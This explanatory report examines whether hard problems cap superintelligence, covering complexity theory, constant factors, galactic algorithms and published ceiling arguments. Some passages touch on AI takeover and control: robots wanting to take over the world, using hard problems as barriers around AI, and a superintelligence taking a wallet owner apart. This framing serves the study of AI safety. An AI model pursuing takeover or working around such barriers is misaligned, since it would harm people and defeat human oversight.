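# Do hard problems limit superintelligence? How to judge arguments from asymptotic complexity, constant factors and chaos

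## What complexity theory measures and what it leaves out

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and how those amounts grow as the problems get larger. Its best-known results are about hardness. Thousands of ordinary-looking problems in scheduling, routing, logic and design have no known fast method that works every time, and most researchers believe none exists. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what this implies for superintelligence, meaning an agent that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some argue that hardness limits superintelligence, because even such an agent cannot finish a computation that would outlast the universe. They often also cite chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless. Others reply that the theorems describe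 worst cases in the limit of infinite size, and that no agent has to deal with that limit. Judging between these arguments requires knowing fairly exactly what a hardness result establishes.

### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions that share one form. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, you are given a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget, and must decide whether a round trip can visit every city once and stay within the budget. One particular list, with its distances and budget, is an instance. The University of Liverpool's *Introduction to Complexity Theory* treats a yes-or-no problem as an infinite sequence of finite problems, one for each length of input. Much of this report depends on the difference between the sequence and its members.

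An algorithm is a fixed, finite procedure that returns an answer for any instance of a problem. Computer scientists measure how long it takes by counting simple operations (Mole 2025, *Computational Complexity*). The running time T(n) is the largest number of operations the algorithm takes on any instance of size n, where n might count the bits of the input, the cities in a routing problem, or the variables in a formula. Running time is therefore defined by the worst case. If an algorithm finishes within a second on 999,999 of the million inputs of some size and takes a century on the last one, its running time at that size is a century.

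### Big-O notation and the two constants it drops

Raw step counts vary from one machine to the next and with the way a programmer encodes the input. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, a survey by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, gives this as the reason why theorists turned early to growth rates. They write them in big-O notation, which has a short definition:

T(n) is O(f(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c · f(n) for every n ≥ n₀.

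Take T(n) = 3n² + 50n + 200. With c = 4, T(n) ≤ cn² holds from n₀ = 54 onwards, and with c = 253 it holds from n₀ = 1, so T(n) is O(n²) either way. The definition requires only that some such pair of constants exists, and either can be arbitrarily large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that an algorithm that takes 2^1000 · n steps counts as O(n), and so as feasible by the usual standard. Nobody could run it even for n = 1, because the multiplier 2^1000 is so large, but that multiplier is a constant factor, which big-O leaves out. Because n₀ can also be large, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps for every n up to a trillion, and n² steps after that, is still O(n²).

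The notation can also mislead in the other direction. A running time of 2^(0.000001n) is exponential, so it counts as infeasible by the same standard, but at n = 1,000,000 it is two steps. It stays below n² until n reaches about 51 million.

The table gives four running times at four input sizes, first in steps and then in time on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

| Running time | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1000 |
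|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000n | 10,000 (0.00001 s) | 50,000 (0.00005 s) | 100,000 (0.0001 s) | 1,000,000 (0.001 s) |
| n² | 100 (0.0000001 s) | 2,500 (0.0000025 s) | 10,000 (0.00001 s) | 1,000,000 (0.001 s) |
| n³ | 1,000 (0.000001 s) | 125,000 (0.000125 s) | 1,000,000 (0.001 s) | 1,000,000,000 (1 s) |
| 2^n | 1,024 (0.000001 s) | 1.1 × 10^15 (1.1 × 10^6 s, or 13 days) | 1.3 × 10^30 (1.3 × 10^21 s, or 40 trillion years) | 1.1 × 10^301 (1.1 × 10^292 s, or about 3 × 10^284 years) |

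At n = 10, the algorithm whose running time grows most slowly takes the longest of the four, about ten times as long as the exponential one. At n = 50, the exponential algorithm takes two weeks, while the others take a fraction of a millisecond. The constant 1000, which mattered a great deal at n = 10, hardly matters at n = 50, and this is the usual argument for ignoring constants.

In Aaronson's account, that defence rests on experience. Most of the polynomial-time problems that computer scientists care about turn out to need linear, quadratic or cubic time, and most of the others need cⁿ steps by any known method, with c well above 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* adds that very few polynomial-time problems have resisted attempts to bring the constant below 1000 and the exponent below 7. Exceptions include galactic algorithms, whose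 constants are so large that nobody uses them. For the threshold n₀, the worry is that satisfiability (deciding whether a given logical formula can be made true) might take exponential time up to some huge size and get easier only beyond it. *Reasons to care* (2013), a blog post on theoretical computer science, likens this to the idea that the laws of nature change outside the part of the universe we have observed, which is logically possible but unsupported by evidence. That seems right as a default, but it is a judgement about the problems people have studied, and no theorem supports it.

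### Complexity classes and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning O(n^k) steps for some fixed k. One example is whether two whole numbers share a factor larger than 1. Euclid's method settles this by repeated division, and the number of divisions is at most five times the number of decimal digits, so 500 are enough for a pair of 100-digit numbers. Trying every candidate factor in turn could take about 10^100. (The size n here is the number of digits. Measured that way, trying every factor takes exponential time.)

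NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given number x has a factor larger than 1 and no larger than y. If it does, the factor is the certificate, and one division checks it. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", though it is often misread as "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether NP contains any other problems is still unknown. This is the P versus NP question.

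Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. Anyone with a fast method for the second problem can then solve the first quickly by translating the instance and running the method. A standard example reduces 3-SAT to the independent set problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from clauses of three literals can be made true. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause such as "p or q or not-r" is true when at least one of its literals is. The independent set problem is to decide, given some points, lines between some pairs of them, and a number k, whether there are k points with no line between any two. The translation takes three steps.

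1. For every clause, draw three points, label them with the clause's three literals and connect them in a triangle.
2. Draw a line between any two points whose labels contradict each other, such as p and not-p.
3. Set k to the number of clauses.

If k points have no line between them, they must include exactly one from each triangle, and no two of their labels conflict, so making those literals true satisfies every clause. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one literal true in each clause, and choosing one such point from each triangle gives the k points. A formula with 100 clauses becomes a drawing with 300 points, which a computer produces almost at once. Independent set is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, up to a polynomial difference in running time. But this argument guarantees hard cases only among drawings built from formulas. It doesn't establish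 how hard the problem is for the networks that come up in, say, telecommunications.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is an example. An NP-complete problem, such as 3-SAT, is both NP-hard and in NP. The shortest-trip problem is not in NP because it is not a yes-or-no question, and nobody knows a fast way to check that a proposed trip is the shortest.

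Two larger classes come up in arguments about AI. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win, and an algorithm can try every line of play, reusing the same memory each time. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k, and Go on an n × n board is one of the hardest of them. Each of P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one class in this sequence must be smaller than the next, but they have not proved which.

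### What a hardness result covers

Saying that 3-SAT is hard means that no single algorithm correctly solves every instance within c · n^k steps, for any constants c and k. Each part of this definition narrows the claim.

- It covers every input. An algorithm that is fast on nearly all formulas and slow on a few at each size still counts as slow.
- It asks for exact answers. A trip one per cent longer than the shortest is simply a wrong answer.
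- It concerns one algorithm for all sizes. The same finite program has to cope with ten variables and with 10^100.
- It describes what happens as the size goes to infinity. A method that is fast up to a billion variables and slow beyond does not refute it.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly observes that complexity results mostly concern the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general solutions, and concludes that they have no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do. The description is fair, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. As Aaronson replies to a similar objection, whole branches of the field study what happens without these conditions, and some problems remain hard. For many NP problems, for instance, finding even a reasonably close approximation in polynomial time is impossible unless P = NP. These conditions therefore suggest where to look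 for a way around a hardness result, but someone still has to find out whether there is one.

### Lookup tables

The last two items on the list imply that no finite set of instances is hard in the asymptotic sense. For any such set, such as all 3-SAT formulas with up to 1000 variables, there is an algorithm that stores the right answers in a table and only has to look them up. The theorem about Go concerns boards of every size, so it doesn't apply to the ordinary 19 × 19 board alone, which has a finite number of positions. Similarly, if a fast algorithm for 3-SAT failed on only finitely many formulas, a programmer could fix it by adding a table of the right answers for those formulas. So if P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for 3-SAT fails on infinitely many formulas, though these may be rare.

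*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares the table to a person who multiplies faster because they know some products by heart, and objects that such a program feels like cheating because it has packed the real computation into its code. Using memory to save time is also a bad choice at almost any interesting size. A table of all products of three-digit numbers has about a million entries. A table for hundred-digit numbers would have about 10^200, while the method taught in school needs only about 10,000 single-digit multiplications to multiply two such numbers.

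Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that computability theory cannot rule out a machine that passes for human. If two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious, a finite table could list every possible history of the exchange with a suitable reply to each. He notes that this table would be far too big for the observed universe, and cites a cosmological estimate of roughly 10^122 bits as the limit for any observable process.

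3-SAT reaches that limit with very few variables. Eight variables allow 448 different clauses, hence 2^448 or about 10^135 formulas, and a table with one bit for each would already exceed the estimate. Yet a laptop can decide any of these formulas immediately by trying all 256 assignments. A table restricted to the few thousand instances that some agent will meet would fit in memory, but the agent would have to know in advance which ones they are, and somebody would have to solve them all to fill it in. The table shows that an asymptotic theorem by itself cannot make any particular instance hard, but the table doesn't make solving one any easier. To learn how long a given instance takes, one has to count steps.

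### Superintelligence is not an infinite computer

The definition of superintelligence given at the start compares an agent with humans, so a superintelligent agent is still bound by physics and logic. Its hardware is finite and takes time to run, and it cannot make a false theorem true. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer checks 2^1000 candidate proofs one by one, and this holds however intelligent the agent that ordered the search is. Faster hardware would not help much either. A machine a million times faster than the one in the table would cut the time for 2^100 steps from 40 trillion years to 40 million. Within any fixed time, it could handle instances 100 times larger with an n³ algorithm, but with a 2^n algorithm it could increase n by only about 20. Exotic physics also seems unlikely to help. Aaronson (2005),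 in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, reviewed proposals ranging from soap bubbles to quantum computers and time travel, and did not believe that any of them would solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

Intelligence can change which problem to attack and which method to use. In his 2017 survey, Aaronson says that P ≠ NP would plausibly restrict human brains just as much as electronic computers. He adds that robots that wanted to take over the world would need better heuristics than the ones humans got from evolution, but would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Heuristics are methods that often work well but come without a guarantee.

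## Setting out the argument that hard problems cap superintelligence

In a ceiling argument, a theorem or conjecture about computation or chaos is the basis for claiming a limit on what any superintelligence can do. Writers have used such arguments to claim that machines will not improve themselves without limit, that mathematicians will keep their jobs, and that fears about AI are mistaken. Their strength is that a hardness result covers all algorithms at once. But if a machine only needs better heuristics than ours, as Aaronson suggests, anyone who believes in a ceiling also has to explain why heuristics would stop improving.

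### Hardness applies to every solver

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, states the argument most plainly. Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR, complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition, whereas "hardness" does. He says two abstractions make complexity theory general. The theory leaves out the details of the machine, so its results hold for any computer that works on principles engineers now know. It also classifies a problem by all the possible methods for solving it, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A superintelligence on an ordinary computer would be running some algorithm, so a hardness result would apply to it too, no matter who or what designed the algorithm.

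Adams concludes that "there are no gods, even in the pure land of bits." He expects a superintelligence to get stuck on computation before it can act on the physical world, because hard problems turn up in so many ordinary tasks. He says discussions of superintelligence usually assume unlimited computing power and ask only whether the machine could act physically, for instance by seizing a power grid. He also suggests that engineers build barriers around AI out of hard problems, much as cryptographers design ciphers that an attacker can break only by solving one.

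There is good evidence that hard problems are common. Aaronson writes that the great majority of real-world NP problems not known to be in P are NP-complete. Adams is less careful about how certain we can be that these problems are hard. He speaks of settled theorems and says that all serious people who study the question believe P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is still a conjecture. Aaronson notes that the computer scientist Donald Knuth has speculated that someone will prove P = NP without finding a usable algorithm.

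Undecidability doesn't depend on any such conjecture. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs. One example is determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* separates tasks that are impossible "in principle" from those that are impossible "in practice", which is where NP-completeness belongs.

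### Faster machines and better heuristics

Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that faster computers will not be enough to overcome hard problems. He was writing against the idea of a technological singularity, which he defined as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only the runaway growth. One of his six arguments against it, from computational complexity, is that even exponential growth in performance is too slow for algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially.

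Suppose that computing power doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades. With a 2^n algorithm, 20 years of doubling adds only ten to the largest n a machine can handle in the same time. An algorithm that needs n! steps (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) gains even less, because n! grows faster than any fixed exponential. Moving from n = 20 to n = 21 requires 21 times the computing power, and in 20 years the machine gets only from n = 20 to n = 22.

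Walsh then raises the main objection to his own argument, which is that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, while much of AI uses heuristics to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case. He answers that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, or even approximately. He gives no example, but the theorems on approximation mentioned earlier support him if P ≠ NP.

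Aaronson gives a further reason to take this answer seriously. He thinks the common experience that heuristics nearly always find a good enough solution in practice is biased, because nobody tries the searches that look hopeless. One of his examples is a search for a 10-megabyte program that would reproduce most of Wikipedia within a reasonable time. Checking a candidate would be easy, but there are about 10^24,000,000 of them. If P = NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, people could seriously consider such a search. In a discussion of his blog post *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he adds that explicitly asking for an optimal solution often leads people to the hard instances.

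So Walsh is probably right that some problems will defeat even very good heuristics. But his conclusion about runaway growth follows only if designing a more intelligent machine is one of those problems. In another of his six arguments, he suggests that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the writer Ramez Naam has built a model of self-improvement on a similar assumption. Walsh offers this only as a possibility, and no theorem about 3-SAT or routing establishes it. Complexity theory classifies exactly defined problems, and nobody has given an exact definition of "design a more intelligent machine".

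### Brains and machines face the same limits

If hardness applies to every solver, it applies to people too. This is a problem for the version of the argument in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*, a Scientific American essay by Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Myhrvold argues against predictions of mass unemployment. He writes that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so for now, people who can push back the boundary of hard problems will not run out of work. He also cites the history of NASA, which still employed people to do calculations by hand in the 1960s. Electronic computers took over the arithmetic, but the programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now at NASA far outnumber those earlier workers, because each gain in computing power opened up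 new problems that needed human help.

The history is a reasonable argument about jobs, but the hardness results add little to it. People have no advantage over machines on a problem that no algorithm solves efficiently. People at NASA contributed better methods, but complexity theory doesn't imply that only humans can invent methods, and machines now invent some of them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists faster algorithms for multiplying matrices among the things AI systems have produced, along with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

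In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a general critique of ceiling arguments, Gwern Branwen finds a counterexample in Myhrvold's own text, which mentions that programs play chess and Go at a superhuman level. To beat the best humans, the programs only had to choose better moves than people, who also rely on imperfect heuristics. They did not have to overcome the hardness of these games on boards of every size.

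Aaronson's remark about brains and computers matters because P ≠ NP would restrict both, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. He makes the same point about mathematics on his blog, where he asks how humans manage to prove theorems if it is so hard. His answer is that human mathematics is very hit-or-miss and relies on heuristics that came from a billion years of evolution and a few thousand years of mathematical culture. P ≠ NP gives no reason to think these heuristics are the best possible.

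The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued both sides of this question. In 2015 he argued that if P ≠ NP, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and that those solutions will improve through more hardware, not higher intelligence. If that were true, a superintelligence would do no better on such problems than a person with the same computer. But P ≠ NP doesn't imply that only hardware can improve the solutions. Suppose one solver knows an exact algorithm for a problem that takes 2^n steps, and a cleverer one finds an algorithm that takes 1.3^n. Both are exponential, so the discovery is compatible with P ≠ NP. Yet with a trillion steps each, the first solver can handle instances up to n = 39 and the second up to n = 105.

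Yampolskiy (2017), replying to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives these limits less weight. He says undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He accepts that intelligence has physical and theoretical limits but suggests they may be too far away to matter in practice. He also suggests that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine would avoid most of the limits, but this argument is weaker, given Aaronson's doubts about exotic physics.

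### From hard problems to small effects

Even a correct claim about hard problems says nothing yet about what AI will do to the world. Branwen fills in the missing steps. Slightly condensed, the premises are these:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes. Examples include route planning, 3-SAT, training neural networks, proving theorems and playing Go.
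2. An agent can solve such a task only when the instance is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. A slightly greater reward has only small consequences in the long term.

It follows that an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences. Branwen extends this conclusion to all AIs by adding the premise that if each has small consequences, so do all of them together.

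Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the five premises questionable or false. The first objection is roughly that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and agents often need neither. Branwen also argues that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ greatly in speed, and that one of them can acquire more hardware. The last objection is that a slight advantage can decide who wins everything in a competition, and slight advantages can build up over time.

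The extra premise about all AIs together is also open to doubt. Branwen considers whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. An emulated person would be no better at 3-SAT than the original. But anyone with enough hardware could run millions of copies, and this would very likely change a lot.

The list is useful because it shows how many premises are missing from a ceiling argument that moves directly from NP-hardness to reassurance. It has two limitations. First, Branwen assembled it from the writings of several people, some of whom would reject parts of it. Walsh, for example, expects AI to have a large effect on work and war even without a singularity, so refuting the premise about small rewards would not affect his argument. Second, refuting a premise removes only one reason for believing the conclusion. AI might still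 have small effects for another reason, such as slow regulation or a shortage of electricity.

### Three conclusions that need separate support

People who discuss limits on superintelligence often move between three claims: that it would not be omniscient, that it would not have a large lead over humans, and that it would not have large consequences. Hardness results support these claims to very different degrees.

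The existence of hard problems implies almost immediately that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, and for undecidable problems this follows without any unproven conjecture. Both sides accept this, and very few people would dispute Adams's claim that there are no gods in the land of bits. Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but they are certain that progress far beyond the human level would not by itself make a machine omnipotent, or guarantee that it could cure ageing or build nanobots that reshape matter at will. Branwen says that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

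To rule out a large lead, we also have to know how close humans already are to the limit. Walsh writes that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit, and little reason to suppose that the limit is far beyond it. That seems a fair summary of what we can conclude from complexity theory about intelligence in general. For a particular task, we can often learn more by comparing human performance with a proven bound or with the best known algorithm. In Go, for example, programs already beat the best human players.

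To judge whether an agent could bring about some outcome, we need to know which problems it would have to solve. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* suggested that combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search, might be a soft limit on the power of intelligence. The author replied that even a superintelligence probably could not break some ciphers, but that this would hardly protect the owner of a bitcoin wallet if the machine could take the owner and the computer apart atom by atom. The author admitted that developing such a technology might itself require solving an intractable problem. As weak evidence against this, the author noted that humans designed engines and computer processors, which might also have looked like hopeless searches to someone who did not know the outcome.

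Adams needs a claim of this third kind. He wants to show that worries about AI do not justify extreme measures such as a halt to research. Hardness supports that conclusion only if the actions people fear depend on problems that the machine could not solve or get around. Adams makes a good case for asking which problems a feared action involves, but he does not show that any particular action depends on such a problem, and he says he has no complete way of applying the methods of cryptography to AI safety.

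### Questions to ask of a ceiling argument

Suppose someone claims that no superintelligence could run a country's freight network much better than people do, because finding the best routes is NP-hard. Before accepting this, or any other ceiling argument, one should ask:

1. How long would the computation take at the sizes that actually occur? A network has a certain number of lorries and depots, and the answer depends on constant factors as well as on the growth rate.
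2. Has anyone proved the hardness, or does it rest on a conjecture? If it rests on a conjecture, how strong is the evidence, and does the claim need P ≠ NP or something stronger?
3. Are real instances as hard as the worst case? Roads, towns and delivery times follow patterns that the instances in a hardness proof may lack.
4. Would an approximate answer do, or could the agent change the problem? A plan one per cent longer than the best might be good enough, and moving a depot might make the routes easier to plan.
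5. Does any hard problem remain after these checks, and does the agent have to solve it? Some problems, such as breaking a well-designed cipher, are hard on purpose.
6. If the claim is about prediction, how far ahead does the agent have to see? Traffic and weather may be chaotic, but the agent might be able to control some of what it cannot forecast, or change its plan as events unfold.
7. What is a small advantage worth? Saving two per cent of fuel could be trivial for one company and decisive for another that competes on price.

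## Computing the running time at real sizes: constant factors and galactic algorithms

The first question on that list is how long the computation would take at the input sizes that occur in practice, and answering it is mostly arithmetic. Often the decision is which of two algorithms to run.

### The crossover size

Suppose one algorithm takes C · n^a steps and another takes n^b, where a is smaller than b. The first has the better growth rate, but it carries a constant factor C. It is the faster of the two when C · n^a < n^b. Dividing both sides by n^a gives C < n^(b−a), so the two running times are equal at

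n* = C^(1/(b−a)).

This is the crossover size. The algorithm with the better growth rate loses at every size below n* and wins at every size above it. (If the second algorithm has a constant of its own, C stands for the ratio of the two.)

The textbook way of multiplying two n × n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. Programmers sometimes use a method with exponent 2.81, and theorists now have methods with exponents close to 2.25. With a = 2.25, b = 2.81 and C = 10^9, a constant invented for illustration, the formula gives n* = 10^(9/0.56), or about 10^16.

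A matrix of that size has about 10^32 entries, and multiplying two such matrices takes about 10^45 steps with either algorithm. A machine that does 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^19 years. With this constant, the algorithm with exponent 2.81 would be faster for every pair of matrices that anyone could multiply.

The crossover size is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents, as the table shows.

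| Constant C | b − a = 1 | b − a = 0.56 | b − a = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 61 | 180,000 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 230,000 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 10^9 | 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^47 |

Halving the gap between the exponents squares the crossover size, so a slightly better exponent is useful only if the constant hardly increases. This counts against the expectation that a superintelligence will transform computing by finding algorithms with slightly better exponents, and equally against ceiling arguments that treat the best known exponent as a measure of how fast a computation can run.

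### Strassen's algorithm

The method with exponent 2.81 has a small enough constant. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices directly from the definition takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven multiplications and 18 additions, and mathematicians later proved that seven multiplications is the minimum, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) recounts. The entries can themselves be matrices. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 5,000 × 5,000 blocks, which can be divided again in the same way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes how the saving grows as Strassen's method is repeated at each level. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of the textbook method's eight, so the exponent is log₂7, or about 2.81.

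If we count additions as well as multiplications, the textbook method takes 2n³ − n² operations. Using Strassen's trick once, and the textbook method for the seven half-size products, takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n². By this estimate, using Strassen's trick once takes fewer operations when n is above 15.

On real computers, the textbook method is usually faster than Strassen's until n reaches a few hundred. Strassen's extra additions are slow because they move a lot of data for the little arithmetic they do. Counting operations therefore underestimates the crossover by a factor of ten or more, though it correctly predicts that the crossover falls within the range of matrix sizes people use. Finding the actual crossover requires timing the programs.

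### What extra computing power buys

Suppose that n is the largest size an algorithm can handle in the time available, and that the computer then becomes F times faster. Call the new largest size m. For an algorithm that takes C · n^k steps, m has to satisfy

C · m^k = F · C · n^k, so m = F^(1/k) · n.

For an algorithm that takes C · 2^n steps, the condition is

C · 2^m = F · C · 2^n, so m = n + log₂F.

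The constant factor cancels in both cases. More computing power multiplies the size in the first case but only adds to it in the second. The first section gave the results for n³ and 2^n on a machine a million times faster, and the table adds three other running times.

| Running time | New largest size |
|---|---|
| n² | 1000 × n |
| n^2.81 | about 136 × n |
| n³ | 100 × n |
| 1.3^n | n + 53 |
| 2^n | n + 20 |

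The last row is good evidence for a ceiling on what an agent can achieve by buying hardware. If a company can schedule 40 jobs exactly with a 2^n algorithm, a millionfold increase in computing power lets it schedule 60. The polynomial rows are evidence against such a ceiling, because an agent with much more hardware can handle much larger instances.

But an exponential running time doesn't always make the gain small. If the running time is 2^(0.000001n), as in the first section, the same millionfold speedup adds 20 million to n. The formulas also assume that the algorithm stays the same. In the earlier example with a trillion steps, replacing a 2^n algorithm with a 1.3^n one raised the largest size from 39 to 105. Reaching 105 with the old algorithm would require hardware about 4 × 10^19 times faster. A ceiling argument based on the last row therefore needs a reason to think that nobody will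 find a better algorithm, or that the running time of any better one will still grow too quickly.

### Galactic algorithms

In 2010, the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for an algorithm that has an excellent growth rate but that nobody will ever run on data found on Earth, usually because its crossover size is too large.

Faster methods for multiplying whole numbers include both useful and galactic algorithms. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Around 1956, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could have a better growth rate. Anatoly Karatsuba refuted this with a method, published in 1962, that takes about n^1.58 steps. Software uses it for numbers with a few hundred digits or more. Decades later, Karatsuba suggested that Kolmogorov had probably assumed that, after people had used the school method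 for so long, someone would have found a better one if it existed.

In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached a running time of n log n with an algorithm that converts the multiplication into a Fourier transform in 1729 dimensions. (A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies.) Their proof covers numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits. The exponent 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38, so writing out that minimum number of bits would take about 2 × 10^38 decimal digits. For shorter numbers, the algorithm uses an older method.

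Harvey and van der Hoeven chose their constants to make the proof convenient, so the size at which the proof applies may differ from the size at which the algorithm becomes faster than older ones. They hoped that refinements might make it practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits. Even then, the gain would be small, because Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen's 1971 algorithm takes n log n log log n steps, and log₂ log₂ n is only about 5.3 for a trillion bits. *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* (2026) cites a 2026 paper in which OpenAI claims a growth rate slightly below n log n. That algorithm is a variant of the same technique, so it would be just as galactic.

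Sorting networks have better-documented constants. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of components that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Components that work on different pairs can operate at the same time, so the running time depends on the number of rounds. If L is log₂n, where n is the number of items, Ken Batcher's 1968 network takes L(L + 1)/2 rounds. In 1983, Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi designed the AKS network, which takes a number of rounds proportional to L, so its running time grows more slowly with n.

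In 1992, Vašek Chvátal worked out the constant for a later version of the AKS network. It sorts 2^L items in at most 1830L − 58,657 rounds when L is at least 78. At L = 78, that is 84,083 rounds, against 3,081 for Batcher's network. Chvátal's bound falls below Batcher's count only when L passes about 3,627, or more than 2^3627 items, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

A polynomial-time algorithm can also be impractical. One graph theory problem asks whether a large network contains a given small pattern as a "minor", meaning that deleting points and lines and merging neighbouring points can produce the pattern. A general algorithm solves this in polynomial time for any fixed pattern, but even for patterns with four points, its constant factor is larger than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. So proving that a problem is in P does not by itself refute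 a ceiling argument about it.

Some impractical ideas become practical. In 1960, Robert Gallager proposed low-density parity-check codes, which protect a message from noise by adding bits that each depend on a few bits of the message. The receiver corrects errors by repeatedly checking these small groups. The codes performed much better than others of the time, but hardware was too slow to decode them, and engineers largely ignored them. Researchers rediscovered them in 1996, and Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use them.

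If computing power doubled every two years, it grew by a factor of about 260,000 between 1960 and 1996, enough to close a large gap. A crossover like the one at 10^16 is far harder to reach. A machine that does 10^18 steps a second would have to double in speed about 74 times to finish that multiplication within a day. Better algorithms can also shrink a constant, and a superintelligence might be good at finding them. Whether a galactic algorithm could become useful therefore depends on how large its constant is and on whether the algorithm's main idea requires a constant that large or the constant was chosen to make the proof easier.

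### Universal search

The most extreme galactic algorithm is a method for finding algorithms. Leonid Levin described it in 1973 as a three-part procedure for any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as finding values that make a logical formula true.

1. List all possible programs, and run them side by side.
2. Give a program of length ℓ bits a share of about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time.
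3. Check every answer that a program produces, and stop at the first correct one.

If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin's search takes about 2^ℓ · t steps, including the time for checking. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the instance, so the search has the best possible growth rate for every such problem, up to the cost of checking. If P = NP, it finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, and people have had the algorithm for half a century without being able to prove that it runs that fast. But for a program of only 1000 bits, or 125 characters, the constant factor is 2^1000, about 10^301.

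Marcus Hutter extended the idea in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct and runs within a certain time, then runs the fastest program it has found. For large enough instances, it takes at most about five times as long as the best program with such a proof. The proof search adds the same amount of time whatever the size of the instance, but if the shortest suitable proof has 1000 bits, the algorithm has to go through roughly 2^1000 candidates first.

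For problems with quickly checkable solutions, no algorithm that a superintelligence could invent would have a better growth rate than the universal search Levin described in 1973. But a clever designer who writes a good 1000-bit program saves a factor of 10^301 compared with searching for it blindly. Big-O notation discards that saving as a constant, so an unchanged growth rate is no evidence that the designer's contribution is small.

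### Matrix multiplication with exponent 2.25

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number that the exponents of possible algorithms can approach. Strassen's algorithm shows that ω is at most 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reports that researchers had lowered the bound to 2.371339 by 2024 and that another group reached 2.371177 in 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This was a far larger improvement than the previous one, which was in the fourth decimal place.

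The original 13-page proof does not construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released that month, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass then found an explicit algorithm that takes O(n^(2.25+γ)) steps for any γ > 0.

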